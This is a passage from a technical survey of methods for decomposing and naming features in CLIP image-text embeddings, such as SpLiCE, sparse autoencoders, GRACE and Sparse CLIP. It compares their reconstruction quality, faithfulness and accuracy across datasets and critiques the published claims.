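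The paper tested this on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of organisms. It made the five nested dictionaries the same sizes as five levels of the biological classification, from 3 kingdoms to 1,536 families. For each feature, it took the 16 photographs that activate it most and found the deepest level of the classification that each pair of species shares. If the hierarchy worked perfectly, this depth would rise steadily from the first group of features to the last. The average depths for the five groups were 3.3, 2.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1. Later features are somewhat more specific, but the steps don't match the biological levels.

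### Finding a name for each feature

The standard naming method comes from Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained an autoencoder with an l1 penalty on CLIP embeddings of images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. They then passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder and gave each atom the closest word:

$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v}\;\cos(c_j,\,g_v)$$

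where g_v is the text embedding of word v. The reasoning is that an atom is what the decoder would produce for an image containing only that concept, and CLIP's training places such an image near its caption. In one of their examples, a picture of a ball pit activates features named "colourful", "spheres" and "fence". The images that most activate the feature named "asleep" show sleeping animals of different species, even in datasets that Rao and colleagues hadn't used for training.

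They chose those examples from atoms that lie close to their names. To test the others too, they ran a user study on features with high, intermediate and low cosine similarity to their names. Participants looked at the images that most activated each feature and judged whether the images shared a concept and, if so, whether the name fitted. The autoencoder's features did better than CLIP's original coordinates, and ratings on both questions rose with cosine similarity.

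Features in the low group often had no consistent meaning. Rao and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary would improve the names considerably. That should help where a feature has a clear meaning but the vocabulary lacks the right word, though no word will fit a feature that responds to unrelated images.

The formula always returns a word, because some word is always the closest. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore accept a name only if it passes three tests. Its cosine similarity with the atom must exceed 0.42, it must be at least twice as similar as the second-best word, and each feature may keep only one concept. Of the 6,144 features in their reverse-weighted Matryoshka model, 140 (2.3%) had a name that passed. The highest count at this width was 238, for TopK with k = 64, which was one of the worst autoencoders at reconstruction.

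These counts probably understate how many features have a clear meaning. The vocabulary includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so even a perfect feature for blue would fail the second test. Conversely, a broad word such as "mammal" may be close to both a cat feature and a dog feature, and would be too vague a name for either.

The threshold of 0.42 also depends on whether the autoencoder's vector b is subtracted from the word embeddings before they are compared with the atoms. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, as the encoder does from its inputs, matches that had scored about 0.5 scored about 0.2, though over 95% of concepts kept the same best feature. They chose not to subtract b because the higher scores agreed better with their own inspection. Cosine similarities from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers treat b in the same way.

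Looking at what activates a feature is a better check. One feature in the reverse-weighted model is named "trio", and the captions that activate it include "family of three on summer vacation" and one that begins "person, person and myself". These captions describe groups of three without using the word "trio", and the autoencoder was trained only on images. At least some features therefore respond to the same concept in both images and text.

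### Features for images and features for text

Such features seem to be the exception when one autoencoder is trained on images and text together. The Kempner Institute measured this with a modality score, the share of a feature's average activation that comes from images:

$$\frac{\text{mean weight on images}}{\text{mean weight on images}+\text{mean weight on texts}}$$

A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, 0 means only texts do, and 0.5 means both do equally. On all four models, most features had scores close to 0 or 1. The split was even sharper among the features that matter most for reconstruction. In an autoencoder for SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features had about 99% of the total weight. Across the models, nearly all of the weight was on features for a single modality.

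According to the Kempner Institute, the sparsity step can separate the modalities even when an atom's direction doesn't. Suppose dog photographs score 0.5 on a "dog" feature, captions about dogs score 0.4, and only values above 0.45 make the top k. The feature will then respond only to the photographs, although its direction is about equally relevant to both.

To test this, the researchers used each atom as a classifier to tell images from texts. Many atoms did little better than chance, especially for CLIP and AIMv2, and the researchers took this as a sign that those atoms represent meaning shared by both modalities. But an atom for dogs as they appear in photographs would also do badly, because most images and most texts have nothing to do with dogs. Near-chance accuracy shows only that an atom doesn't point along the overall gap between images and texts, not that the same direction means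 "dog" in both.

The Kempner Institute argues that pairs of features connect the two modalities instead. Its bridge score for an image feature and a text feature multiplies how strongly the two activate on matching image-text pairs by the cosine similarity of their atoms. For example, an image feature for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

Three papers from 2026 try to explain or repair the split, and they disagree about what causes it.

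Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, blame the training objective, which rewards only reconstruction. They prove that any fully split dictionary can be extended so that every matching image and text share a feature. But the proof allows one extra atom for each pair, which would mean millions of atoms for a typical training set. It therefore gives little evidence that a shared dictionary of practical size exists.

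Their practical remedy is a penalty on the weights w of an image and v of its caption:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{w_j^2+v_j^2}$$

If the image and the caption each have a weight of 1 on the same feature, the penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41. If the weights are on different features, it is 2. Training also hides the same random features from both inputs, so both must be represented using the remaining ones. Kaushik and colleagues used an autoencoder with 8,192 features, 32 active at a time, and classified images by comparing their weights directly with those of the class names. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% with ordinary TopK to 37.3%, still far below the 68.6% achieved with the original embeddings.

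Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, assume that a concept shared by images and texts should, on average, be equally strong in both. They add a small reward for giving the image and text in a matching pair similar weights, and find that the features active in both modalities then carry all of the alignment between images and texts. The remaining features account for the modality gap. Removing them closes the gap without making the model perform worse, which earlier attempts had mostly failed to do.

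This contradicts the Kempner Institute's picture of separate features joined by bridges, even though Thomas Fel worked on both papers. Rewarding shared features could create them artificially, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the reward on artificial data whose true features they knew. When each shared concept had slightly different directions in the two modalities, the reward had no effect. When the directions were identical, it raised the accuracy of matching learned features to true ones from 29% to 52%. The reward didn't create false shared features in this test, but about half of the matches were still wrong.

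### The same concept in two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, question whether a concept has the same direction for images and captions. They trained one autoencoder on images and another on captions, then looked for pairs of features that activate together on matching inputs. In one pair that responds to baseball, the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.67, but their atoms have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. For a pair that responds to policemen, the cosine similarity is 0.50. The pattern held for CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2, even among the most strongly correlated pairs. Some of the difference may be noise, since two autoencoders don't learn identical atoms even from the same data.

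If the directions really differ, forcing them together has a cost that is easy to calculate. Let ρ be the cosine between the image atom and the text atom. The best single replacement lies halfway between them and has a cosine of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each. It therefore leaves this share of each one's squared length unexplained:

$$1-\frac{1+\rho}{2}=\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For baseball, that is 21%. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct will keep two atoms if it has room for them. The Kempner Institute observed this split.

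Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two autoencoders separate and match their features afterwards, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They compared this with the other two remedies on CLIP ViT-B/32, using only the sparse weights to match images with texts:

| Training | Reconstruction error on MSCOCO | Right caption ranked first | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
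|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| With Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| With Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards is clearly best at finding captions, and it doesn't worsen reconstruction as the penalty does. The penalty is slightly better for classification. The result for the reward is less informative because Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK autoencoder, while Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for an autoencoder that picks features one at a time.

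The two accounts of the geometry may also be compatible. Suppose the image and text atoms for baseball each consist of the same shared part plus a part specific to their modality. If the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, and the shared part makes up 58% of each atom's squared length, the two atoms have a cosine of 0.58, the value Lee and colleagues measured. A dictionary could describe this with two atoms, one per modality, or with three, one shared and two specific, as Dhimoïla and colleagues do. Both dictionaries would reconstruct the embeddings equally well, so we can't tell which is right from reconstruction alone.

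*SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting separate vision and language models, uses one encoder for all inputs and a separate decoder for each kind of input. A concept then has the same position in the list of weights for every input, but its atom can differ between images and text.

This affects naming, because the standard method compares atoms learned from images with word embeddings. If the image atom for baseball has a cosine of 0.58 with its text counterpart, about two thirds of its squared length (1 − 0.58² ≈ 0.66) is orthogonal to that counterpart. An unrelated word whose embedding aligns with the orthogonal part could be closer to the atom than "baseball" is.

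Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, then listed the names of the atoms that best matched its coefficients. With an ordinary autoencoder, the list included "beautiful blonde" and "bleach", but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With their own method, nearly every name described a blonde person. One exception, "golden retriever", appeared on both lists. They attribute the strange names to the split between modalities, but some of these atoms may really represent pale animals, and the classifier may rely partly on pale colours. Looking at the photographs that activate the "polar bear" atom would show which explanation is right.

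With matched autoencoders, researchers could instead name an image feature using the captions that most activate the matching text feature. This would avoid comparing image atoms with word embeddings, and it could give features such as "trio" a description longer than one word.

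## What task-agnostic and training-free mean

Bhalla and colleagues describe SpLiCE as task-agnostic and say it works without training. Rao and colleagues also call their sparse autoencoder task-agnostic, and Peirone and colleagues say the same of GRACE, but both methods first need training on large image collections. The two labels cover four separate claims, and SpLiCE is the only main method for which all four are true.

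### Four separate claims

- **Frozen encoder:** the method doesn't retrain CLIP.
- **No added training:** it doesn't train anything else either, such as an autoencoder.
- **No concept labels:** nobody has to mark which concepts each image contains.
- **General vocabulary:** the list of concepts doesn't depend on the classification task.

| Method | Frozen encoder | No added training | No concept labels | General vocabulary |
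|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, common words in web captions |
| GRACE | Yes | No, trains a gate network and a matrix | Yes, but uses category labels | Partly, usually mined from captions of its training data |
| EXPLAIN-R | Yes | No, trains a stand-in embedding | Yes, but needs a captioning model | Partly, mined from captions of the images |
| CLIP autoencoders | Yes | No, train the autoencoder | Yes | Yes, names come from common words |
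| CEDAR | Yes | No, trains a rotation | Yes | Yes for the names, but the axes come from ImageNet images |

SpLiCE runs an optimisation for every image, but this isn't training because nothing it computes for one image is used for the next. The other methods train very different numbers of parameters. CEDAR's rotation of a 768-dimensional space has about 295,000 free parameters, while an autoencoder with 6,144 features has over nine million.

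A task-agnostic description also doesn't provide a classifier that works across tasks. Rao and colleagues trained one autoencoder on captioned web images and reused it for ImageNet, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the scene dataset Places365, but they had to train a new linear probe on each dataset's labelled images.

### Models that start from the task

Bhalla and colleagues contrast SpLiCE with concept bottleneck models, which classify images by their concept scores. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. Rocchi and colleagues write most versions in one form. In slightly different notation, an embedding z gives concept scores s and class probabilities p:

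$$s=\sigma(Az+a),\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(Bs+b)$$

A has one row per concept, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimises

$$\text{error of } p \text{ on the class labels}+\lambda\times\text{error of } s \text{ on the concept labels}$$

In the original version, λ is above zero, so every training image of a bird needs a species label and a list of attributes such as "curved beak". Koh and colleagues trained the two steps either together or one after the other.

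If λ is zero, the training images need no concept labels, but the loss no longer ties each score to a named concept, so the rows of A must get their meaning from another source. Post-hoc models take the rows from an existing bank of concept directions. Label-free models prompt a language model for concepts that would help to recognise the classes. Both can reuse a frozen encoder.

A "label-free" model can still require training. Rocchi and colleagues treat the label-free model's concept directions as fixed, but the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the model as learning a projection from the encoder's features to the concepts. All these models also need class labels to train the final classifier.

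A task-specific vocabulary can also be large. According to the survey, the LaBo model uses as many as 10,000 concepts for ImageNet, which makes its decisions difficult to explain. That is two thirds the size of SpLiCE's dictionary, but only ten concepts per class.

IP-OMP, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, is the method in this group most similar to SpLiCE. It also writes a CLIP embedding as a sparse sum of concept vectors, but its dictionary is task-specific and its weights can be negative. Sparse decomposition and a general vocabulary are therefore independent choices.

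Rao and colleagues object that choosing concepts in advance doesn't guarantee that the encoder can detect them. For a bird, a language model might generate the concept "migrates in winter", which no photograph shows. The objection also applies to SpLiCE, because its word list is fixed before anyone checks what CLIP represents. But the words come from captions like those used to train CLIP, so they are at least things people write about pictures.

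A general vocabulary can also reveal concepts that nobody would have listed for the task. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the images in CIFAR100's "woman" class and found "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten most common concepts. They then checked the 600 images and found at least 70 of women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. A language model asked how to recognise a woman might well have omitted those words. Bhalla and colleagues say this kind of audit needs no labels, but they used the class labels to gather the images.

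### Encoders trained to be sparse

Some researchers give up the frozen encoder and train a new model whose embeddings are sparse and non-negative from the start. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *STAIR*, replaced CLIP's final layer with one that produces a weight for each of 30,522 words and word pieces. The layer scores every word at every position in the image or text, and takes the highest score m for each word. The word's weight is then

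$$w=\log(1+\max(m,0))$$

The inner maximum makes negative scores zero, and the logarithm keeps a few words from dominating.

Training adds a penalty to CLIP's usual loss. The penalty is the average weight of each word over a batch, squared and summed over all words. If one word has a weight of 0.5 on every image, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. If ten words each have a weight of 0.5 on a different tenth of the images, each average is 0.05 and the penalty is 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. An l1 penalty would be the same in both cases. The squared penalty discourages words that are active for every image, since they give no information about a particular one.

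Assigning a word to each coordinate didn't ensure that the coordinate represented that word. When Chen and colleagues only replaced the final layer, the model matched images to texts through uncommon words that had little to do with either. They fixed this by training in three stages. In the first, a caption can activate only the words it contains, so the image encoder has to learn those words. In the second, the text encoder learns to match the frozen image encoder. In the third, both train together without restrictions.

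*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) is simpler. It adds a ReLU after CLIP's final projection and widens the embedding from 768 to 55,296 coordinates. It uses no word list or sparsity penalty.

The ReLU produces sparsity because CLIP's loss pushes down the similarity of mismatched pairs. Vectors with signed coordinates can be perpendicular even when they share active coordinates, as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) do. Non-negative vectors can be perpendicular only if no coordinate is active in both, so training encourages unrelated inputs to use different coordinates. Non-negativity also gives the axes a meaning they lack in ordinary CLIP, whose loss doesn't change when the whole space rotates. Rotating a non-negative embedding would usually make some coordinates negative, which a ReLU can't output. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wang and colleagues that non-negative contrastive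 learning is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, the method earlier used to extract parts such as noses and mouths from photographs of faces.

In small trials on 15 million image-text pairs, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and widening the embedding helped only with the ReLU in place. This fits the fact that non-negative weights need more directions to cover the same space. Using an l1 penalty or TopK from the start of training worked less well than the ReLU, perhaps because both forced the embeddings to be sparse before the model had learned much.

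Qin and colleagues could also control sparsity by capping the scale by which CLIP multiplies similarities before the softmax. A lower cap left fewer coordinates active, and they say they can't fully explain why. A plausible explanation is that a lower scale requires a larger gap in similarity between real pairs and mismatches. A gap of 0.2 at a scale of 50 has the same effect on the loss as a gap of 0.25 at a scale of 40. One way to widen the gap is to push the similarity of mismatches closer to zero, which means they share fewer active coordinates.

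Both teams trained an ordinary dense model on the same data for comparison:

| Test | Dense model for STAIR | STAIR | Dense model for Sparse CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 65.1% | 65.6% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Right MSCOCO image ranked first | 36.2% | 41.1% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Right MSCOCO caption ranked first | 53.4% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 59.9% |

Sparse CLIP does better on some other tests, and averages 75.6% on six classification datasets including ImageNet, compared with 75.1% for the dense model. Embeddings can therefore be sparse and non-negative without losing much accuracy. But neither comparison isolates the effect of sparsity. STAIR was trained for 1.2 million steps in total, compared with 600,000 for its dense baseline. Sparse CLIP's wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this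 explains the gains.

They suggest that Sparse CLIP is worse at retrieval because it focuses on the main subject of a picture, while MSCOCO captions mention several things. STAIR's better retrieval suggests that sparsity doesn't always have this effect.

Sparse CLIP is also less readable than its name suggests. An ImageNet photograph activates about 470 coordinates, many times the 10 to 30 concepts that Bhalla and colleagues recommend. Someone has to name each coordinate by looking up which words activate it most, and its meaning can change during training. One coordinate responded to goatees early in training, later to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

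Neither model explains existing embeddings. To use either one, a company whose image search uses CLIP would have to replace the encoder and re-embed every image. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that findings from their sparse models don't directly transfer to existing dense ones.

### What the frozen methods still depend on

Besides CLIP, SpLiCE needs the mean embedding of MSCOCO's images, a vocabulary from LAION's captions and a value for the sparsity penalty λ. Computing the mean takes images but no labels. Choosing λ takes some trial and error. The usual range is 0.2 to 0.3, but when Peirone and colleagues applied SpLiCE to video, they used 0.1 for two of their datasets, which gave around 40 concepts per clip, and 0.15 for a third.

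SpLiCE's claim to a general vocabulary is weakest on ImageNet, where adding the class names to the dictionary raises accuracy significantly. The method is still training-free after this change, but its vocabulary now depends on the task. The gain is also little evidence of whether common words can describe the images. Zero-shot classification compares the reconstruction with the embeddings of the class names, so a dictionary that contains those names can supply the answer almost directly. For example, if the description of a duck is mostly "red-breasted merganser", it only repeats the prediction.

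GRACE may work nearly as well without the category labels in its training loss. Peirone and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a video's activity from its concept weights, and the mean average precision was 73.3% with the label term and 72.5% without it. The number of concepts the classifiers used also barely changed. The paper reports this test only for videos.

The methods also differ in how they handle a word added later. SpLiCE only has to embed the word and solve for the decomposition again. GRACE's gate network has one output per concept, so a new word requires more training. In an autoencoder, a new word can only change what a feature is called.

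Rao and colleagues show how much a feature's name can depend on the vocabulary. They had two features named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature the right name. When they removed "bridges" instead, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge, respectively. A reader who saw only "prague" would probably think the feature represented a place.

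### Testing on unfamiliar classes

Peirone and colleagues tested whether training ties GRACE to the classes in its training data. They split ImageNet's classes into five folds, chosen so that the training and test classes shared as few concepts as possible, and trained a separate model for each. On the unseen classes, these models performed very similarly to one trained on all the classes.

This is good evidence that GRACE doesn't simply memorise which words go with which class. But the test is less strict than it sounds, because some concepts are so common that no split can separate them, and all the pictures still come from ImageNet. Peirone and colleagues also don't mention rebuilding the vocabulary for each fold, so it probably contained words mined from captions of the test classes.

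Moving to other datasets is harder. Here GRACE, trained only on ImageNet, classifies dishes and flower species using its reconstructions. One vocabulary comes from machine-written captions of ImageNet photographs, and the other from LAION's web captions:

| Zero-shot accuracy | ImageNet | Food101 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embeddings | 61.9% | 80.9% | 63.4% |
| GRACE, ImageNet captions | 48.0% | 62.7% | 32.1% |
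| GRACE, LAION captions | 47.4% | 61.6% | 25.1% |

With the first vocabulary, GRACE keeps about 78% of CLIP's accuracy on both ImageNet and food, but only 51% on flowers. With LAION's words, it keeps 40% on flowers. GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary on ImageNet and food but not on flowers, though Peirone and colleagues conclude that it is robust overall. The vocabulary doesn't fully explain the weak results on flowers, since a version of GRACE that also trains on captions gets between 28% and 29% there with either list.

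EXPLAIN-R depends even more on the data it learns from. Peirone and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and found that it agreed with CLIP's predictions for 17% of flower images. The original version, which used training and a vocabulary specific to the flower dataset, reached 38%. For food images, the figures were 46% and 64%.

STAIR provides the most direct evidence on satellite and aerial images. Chen and colleagues tested it on nine datasets, including EuroSAT and RESISC45, which show types of land use and landscape from above. Its zero-shot accuracy was lower than the dense model's only on these two, at 51.0% against 52.4% on EuroSAT and 62.8% against 64.3% on RESISC45. Its biggest lead, 11 percentage points, was on photographs of house numbers, where the vocabulary contains the digits.

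The deficits on satellite images are small, and linear probes reversed them. On EuroSAT, probes scored 95.9% with STAIR's word weights and 95.1% with the dense embeddings. On RESISC45, they scored 93.9% and 92.6%. The word weights therefore contain the information needed to classify the images, although a probe with 30,522 inputs has an advantage over one with 512. The deficits seem to come from a poorer match between the words that an aerial photograph activates and the words that its class name activates. A person reading the words could have the same trouble, because a pattern of words can reliably identify a type of farmland without including its name.

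STAIR is also an easier test of a general vocabulary than SpLiCE, because STAIR's encoders were trained to use their word list, while SpLiCE has to fit its word list to an encoder trained without it.

None of these experiments covers medical images. A list of common caption words probably includes few terms for radiological findings. A hospital could add those terms to SpLiCE's dictionary without any training, but they would help only if CLIP's image encoder captures the findings and its text encoder places the terms near the matching images. Someone would have to check this on labelled scans.

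## How much of the embedding survives

How good a method looks depends heavily on the measure. A sum of ten or twenty words keeps enough of a CLIP embedding to sort photographs into common categories, but it loses much of what CLIP uses to match photographs with captions. Sparse autoencoders can rebuild the embedding almost perfectly, but only with far more active features than anyone could read.

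### Measures that can disagree

The most direct measure is the cosine similarity between an embedding z and its reconstruction ẑ. Papers on autoencoders often report the share of variance left unexplained instead:

$$\frac{\sum\|z-\hat z\|^2}{\sum\|z-\bar z\|^2}$$

Here z̄ is the mean embedding, and the sums run over a set of images. If the mean is subtracted and the reconstruction has the best length for its direction, the two measures are equivalent, because the unexplained share equals 1 − cos². An unexplained share of 25% corresponds to a cosine of 0.87, and 35% corresponds to 0.81. Kubaty and colleagues report these same cosines. Including the mean raises the cosine. If the mean makes up 30% of the squared length, as it roughly does for OpenCLIP's image embeddings, a cosine of 0.5 without the mean becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 with it.

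The other measures use the reconstruction in place of the original embedding. Zero-shot accuracy and probe accuracy are the share of labels predicted correctly. Recall at 1 is the share of searches in which the right caption or image comes first. Faithfulness, as Peirone and colleagues use the word, is how often the reconstruction gives the same prediction as the original embedding, whether or not that prediction is correct. Kumar and Ahuja use a stricter definition, in which a faithful explanation has to represent the model's internal computation, and a reconstruction can fail to do this even when it gives the same answer as CLIP.

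A three-dimensional example shows how these measures can give different results. In it, the class names "dog" and "cat" have text embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so neither has a component in the third direction.

| Embedding | Reconstruction | Cosine | Original prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.81) | (0.86, 0.51, 0) | 0.58 | dog | dog |
| (0.41, 0.40, 0.82) | (0.40, 0.41, 0.82) | 0.9999 | dog | cat |

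The first reconstruction loses two thirds of the embedding's squared length without changing the prediction. The second is nearly perfect, but the prediction changes because the image's top two classes had nearly equal scores.

Suppose the third coordinate records whether the animal faces left or right. After the first reconstruction, a linear probe for this would fall to chance accuracy, but zero-shot accuracy on dogs and cats would stay the same. Zero-shot accuracy is only affected by losses along directions in which the class-name embeddings differ.

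### What SpLiCE's own tests found

Bhalla and colleagues compared their word list with a random dictionary of the same size and with dictionaries learned from MSCOCO's images or captions. The word list did much better at zero-shot classification, but its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings than the random dictionary's. The results were similar for a second encoder (OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50) and a list of 10,000 single words.

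Even a random dictionary can reconstruct a moderate share of an embedding. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given embedding has a cosine of about 0.17 with it, so it explains about 3% of the squared length. Ten such steps explain roughly a quarter and twenty roughly 40%, which correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and 0.63. A result "on par with random" is therefore mediocre rather than near zero, but it does mean that using real words instead of random directions brings no benefit in geometric closeness.

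Accuracy held up well on four further datasets, with 20 to 35 concepts per image:

| Zero-shot accuracy | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC2007 | 92% | 83% |

Bhalla and colleagues call this a minor drop, which is fair for SUN397 and STL10, but on VOC2007 the error rate roughly doubles, from 8% to 17%. That dataset's photographs often contain several labelled objects, so a short list may omit the less prominent ones. The loss is easy to overlook because the table also gives the score CLIP's developers reported, which happens to be 83%, the same as the score after decomposition.

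With 512 concepts, SpLiCE matches CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet and slightly exceeds it on CIFAR100, at 76.8% against 75.0%. A close match was almost guaranteed, because 512 well-chosen atoms can exactly rebuild any vector in the dictionary's cone. The higher CIFAR100 score shows that the reconstruction isn't exact, since an exact copy would score the same as CLIP. A description this long is also no easier to read than the 512-number embedding.

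The probe results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR100, a probe trained on the original embeddings scores 0.97 on those embeddings, 0.97 on reconstructions from 117 concepts and 0.96 on those from three. A probe trained on SpLiCE's output scores 0.95 at every setting. On MIT States, a dataset of objects in different conditions, all scores lie between 0.882 and 0.884, although zero-shot accuracy there is only 0.47.

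Probes usually beat zero-shot classification, but oddly, going from three concepts to 117 makes almost no difference. Bhalla and colleagues call the figures "probing performance" and don't define the score. If it counted a prediction as right whenever the true class was among the top five, for example, the results could well be this high and this flat. Without a definition, the scores are weak evidence that three concepts can identify one class out of a hundred.

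Bhalla and colleagues also tested retrieval on sets of 1,024 MSCOCO samples. The word list did better than every other dictionary when descriptions used few concepts. Above 30 concepts, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding the image for a caption.

### The 2026 comparison

Peirone and colleagues ran the same tests on SpLiCE, EXPLAIN-R and their own method, GRACE, using CLIP ViT-B/32. GRACE and EXPLAIN-R have an advantage on ImageNet because they were trained on its photographs.

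| | ImageNet accuracy | Same prediction as CLIP, ImageNet | Same, Food101 | Same, Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | – | – | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 45.8% | 16.6% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 66.8% | 41.8% |

In Peirone and colleagues' results table, EXPLAIN-R is 2.7 points more accurate than GRACE on ImageNet, although they write that GRACE consistently outperforms both other methods in accuracy and faithfulness. GRACE is the most faithful of the three on ImageNet, but their caption-free variant of EXPLAIN-R beats it there on both measures, with 52.5% accuracy and 67.7% agreement with CLIP. GRACE stays ahead on food and flowers, which neither method had trained on. In a test of recognising actions in videos, SpLiCE was slightly more accurate than GRACE (26.9 against 26.0, compared with 31.3 for the undecomposed encoder)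 but less faithful.

SpLiCE lowers CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 19 points, but it changes the prediction for 49% of the photographs. The changes to the other 30% either cancel out, with one new mistake for every mistake corrected, or replace one wrong class with another. The 49% matters more to someone using SpLiCE to explain why CLIP chose a label, because SpLiCE's description of each of those photographs leads to a different label from the one it is meant to explain.

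Retrieval suffers more than classification:

| | Right caption first, Flickr30k | Same first choice as CLIP | Right image first, MSCOCO | Same first choice as CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.2% | – | 47.5% | – |
| SpLiCE | 36.4% | 40.3% | 29.9% | 38.3% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 45.7% | 44.5% | 47.4% | 39.7% |
| GRACE | 48.5% | 55.2% | 33.6% | 47.4% |

SpLiCE keeps 69% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but only 54% of its recall on Flickr30k. A caption can mention several things, and telling similar captions apart requires details that a short list of concepts tends to drop. SpLiCE still ranks the right caption in the top ten for 75% of images, compared with 94% for CLIP.

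EXPLAIN-R's results on MSCOCO show most clearly why recall and faithfulness need separate columns. It finds the right image as often as CLIP does, yet the two agree on the first choice only 40% of the time. A version trained on Flickr30k even beats CLIP there, ranking the right caption first for 74.5% of images. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* presents EXPLAIN-R as a way to reveal what CLIP's embeddings encode, but a surrogate that outperforms CLIP has presumably added information. The obvious source is the captioning model that supplies its concepts.

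### Why the two papers give such different impressions

SpLiCE lowers accuracy by zero to nine points in Bhalla and colleagues' tables, but by nineteen points in Peirone and colleagues' comparison. Several differences between the two studies could contribute to this gap.

The choice of dataset is probably the largest factor. The small losses come from datasets of common objects and scenes, with between 10 and 397 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to describe in common words. Adding class names to the vocabulary helped Bhalla and colleagues on ImageNet, but Peirone and colleagues list SpLiCE's vocabulary simply as LAION, which suggests that they left the names out.

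The small losses were also measured with fairly long descriptions of 20 to 35 concepts. Peirone and colleagues report the penalty they used for SpLiCE on video but not on images. At the usual penalty of 0.2 to 0.3, descriptions have only 5 to 20 concepts, which alone would lower accuracy.

Both teams used a ViT-B/32, but Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP's, which scored 55.2% on ImageNet in their tests, while the one Peirone and colleagues used scored 61.9%. A more accurate encoder has more accuracy to lose in reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues put each class name into "A photo of a {}", while Peirone and colleagues mention only the labels. The template raised accuracy by 1.3 points in OpenAI's tests, and it would affect the original embeddings as well as the reconstructions, so it can't explain much of the difference between the two teams' results.

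SpLiCE's printed formula adds the image mean without first rescaling the sum of words. Using it as printed would lower accuracy for the same weights. The mean adds the same amount to a given class's score for every image, so classes near the mean would be predicted too often.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to run SpLiCE on ImageNet with both encoders, with and without the class names, at 10, 20 and 35 concepts.

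### Autoencoders get much closer

The Matryoshka autoencoders of Zaigrajew and colleagues reconstruct ImageNet embeddings with cos

ine similarities of 0.997 and 0.999, using more active features than the embedding has dimensions. A linear probe makes the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the original embedding for 98.7% and 99.5% of images, respectively. The TopK autoencoder trained with 64 active features leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.91, and still preserves 93% of the probe's predictions.

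These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 51% for SpLiCE because they come from a larger encoder and from a probe instead of zero-shot classification. A probe trained on labelled images may also produce fewer near-ties between classes.

High cosines are possible with far fewer than a thousand active features. In the comparison by Kubaty and colleagues, all four autoencoders reached a cosine of about 0.87 with averages of 4 to 27 active features. They had an advantage over SpLiCE, though, because they learned their atoms from ImageNet and were tested on it, whereas SpLiCE's atoms are text embeddings of words that weren't chosen for ImageNet.

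Kubaty and colleagues also measured a probe's cross-entropy on reconstructions with equal error. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the right class. With 25% of the variance unexplained, it is 1.95 for the BatchTopK autoencoder and 2.46 for the one with an l1 penalty, which correspond to typical probabilities of 14% and 9% for the right class. The l1 autoencoder does worse even though its cosine is slightly higher. Reconstructions with equal error can therefore lose different amounts of content, which supports Bhalla and colleagues' view that cosine alone is a poor guide.

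Small differences in cosine can still matter. When BatchTopK's unexplained share rises from 25% to 35%, its cosine falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, but the typical probability of the right class falls from 14% to under 4%. Part of this drop may be lost confidence rather than changed predictions, since cross-entropy measures both.

### What is in the part that SpLiCE leaves out

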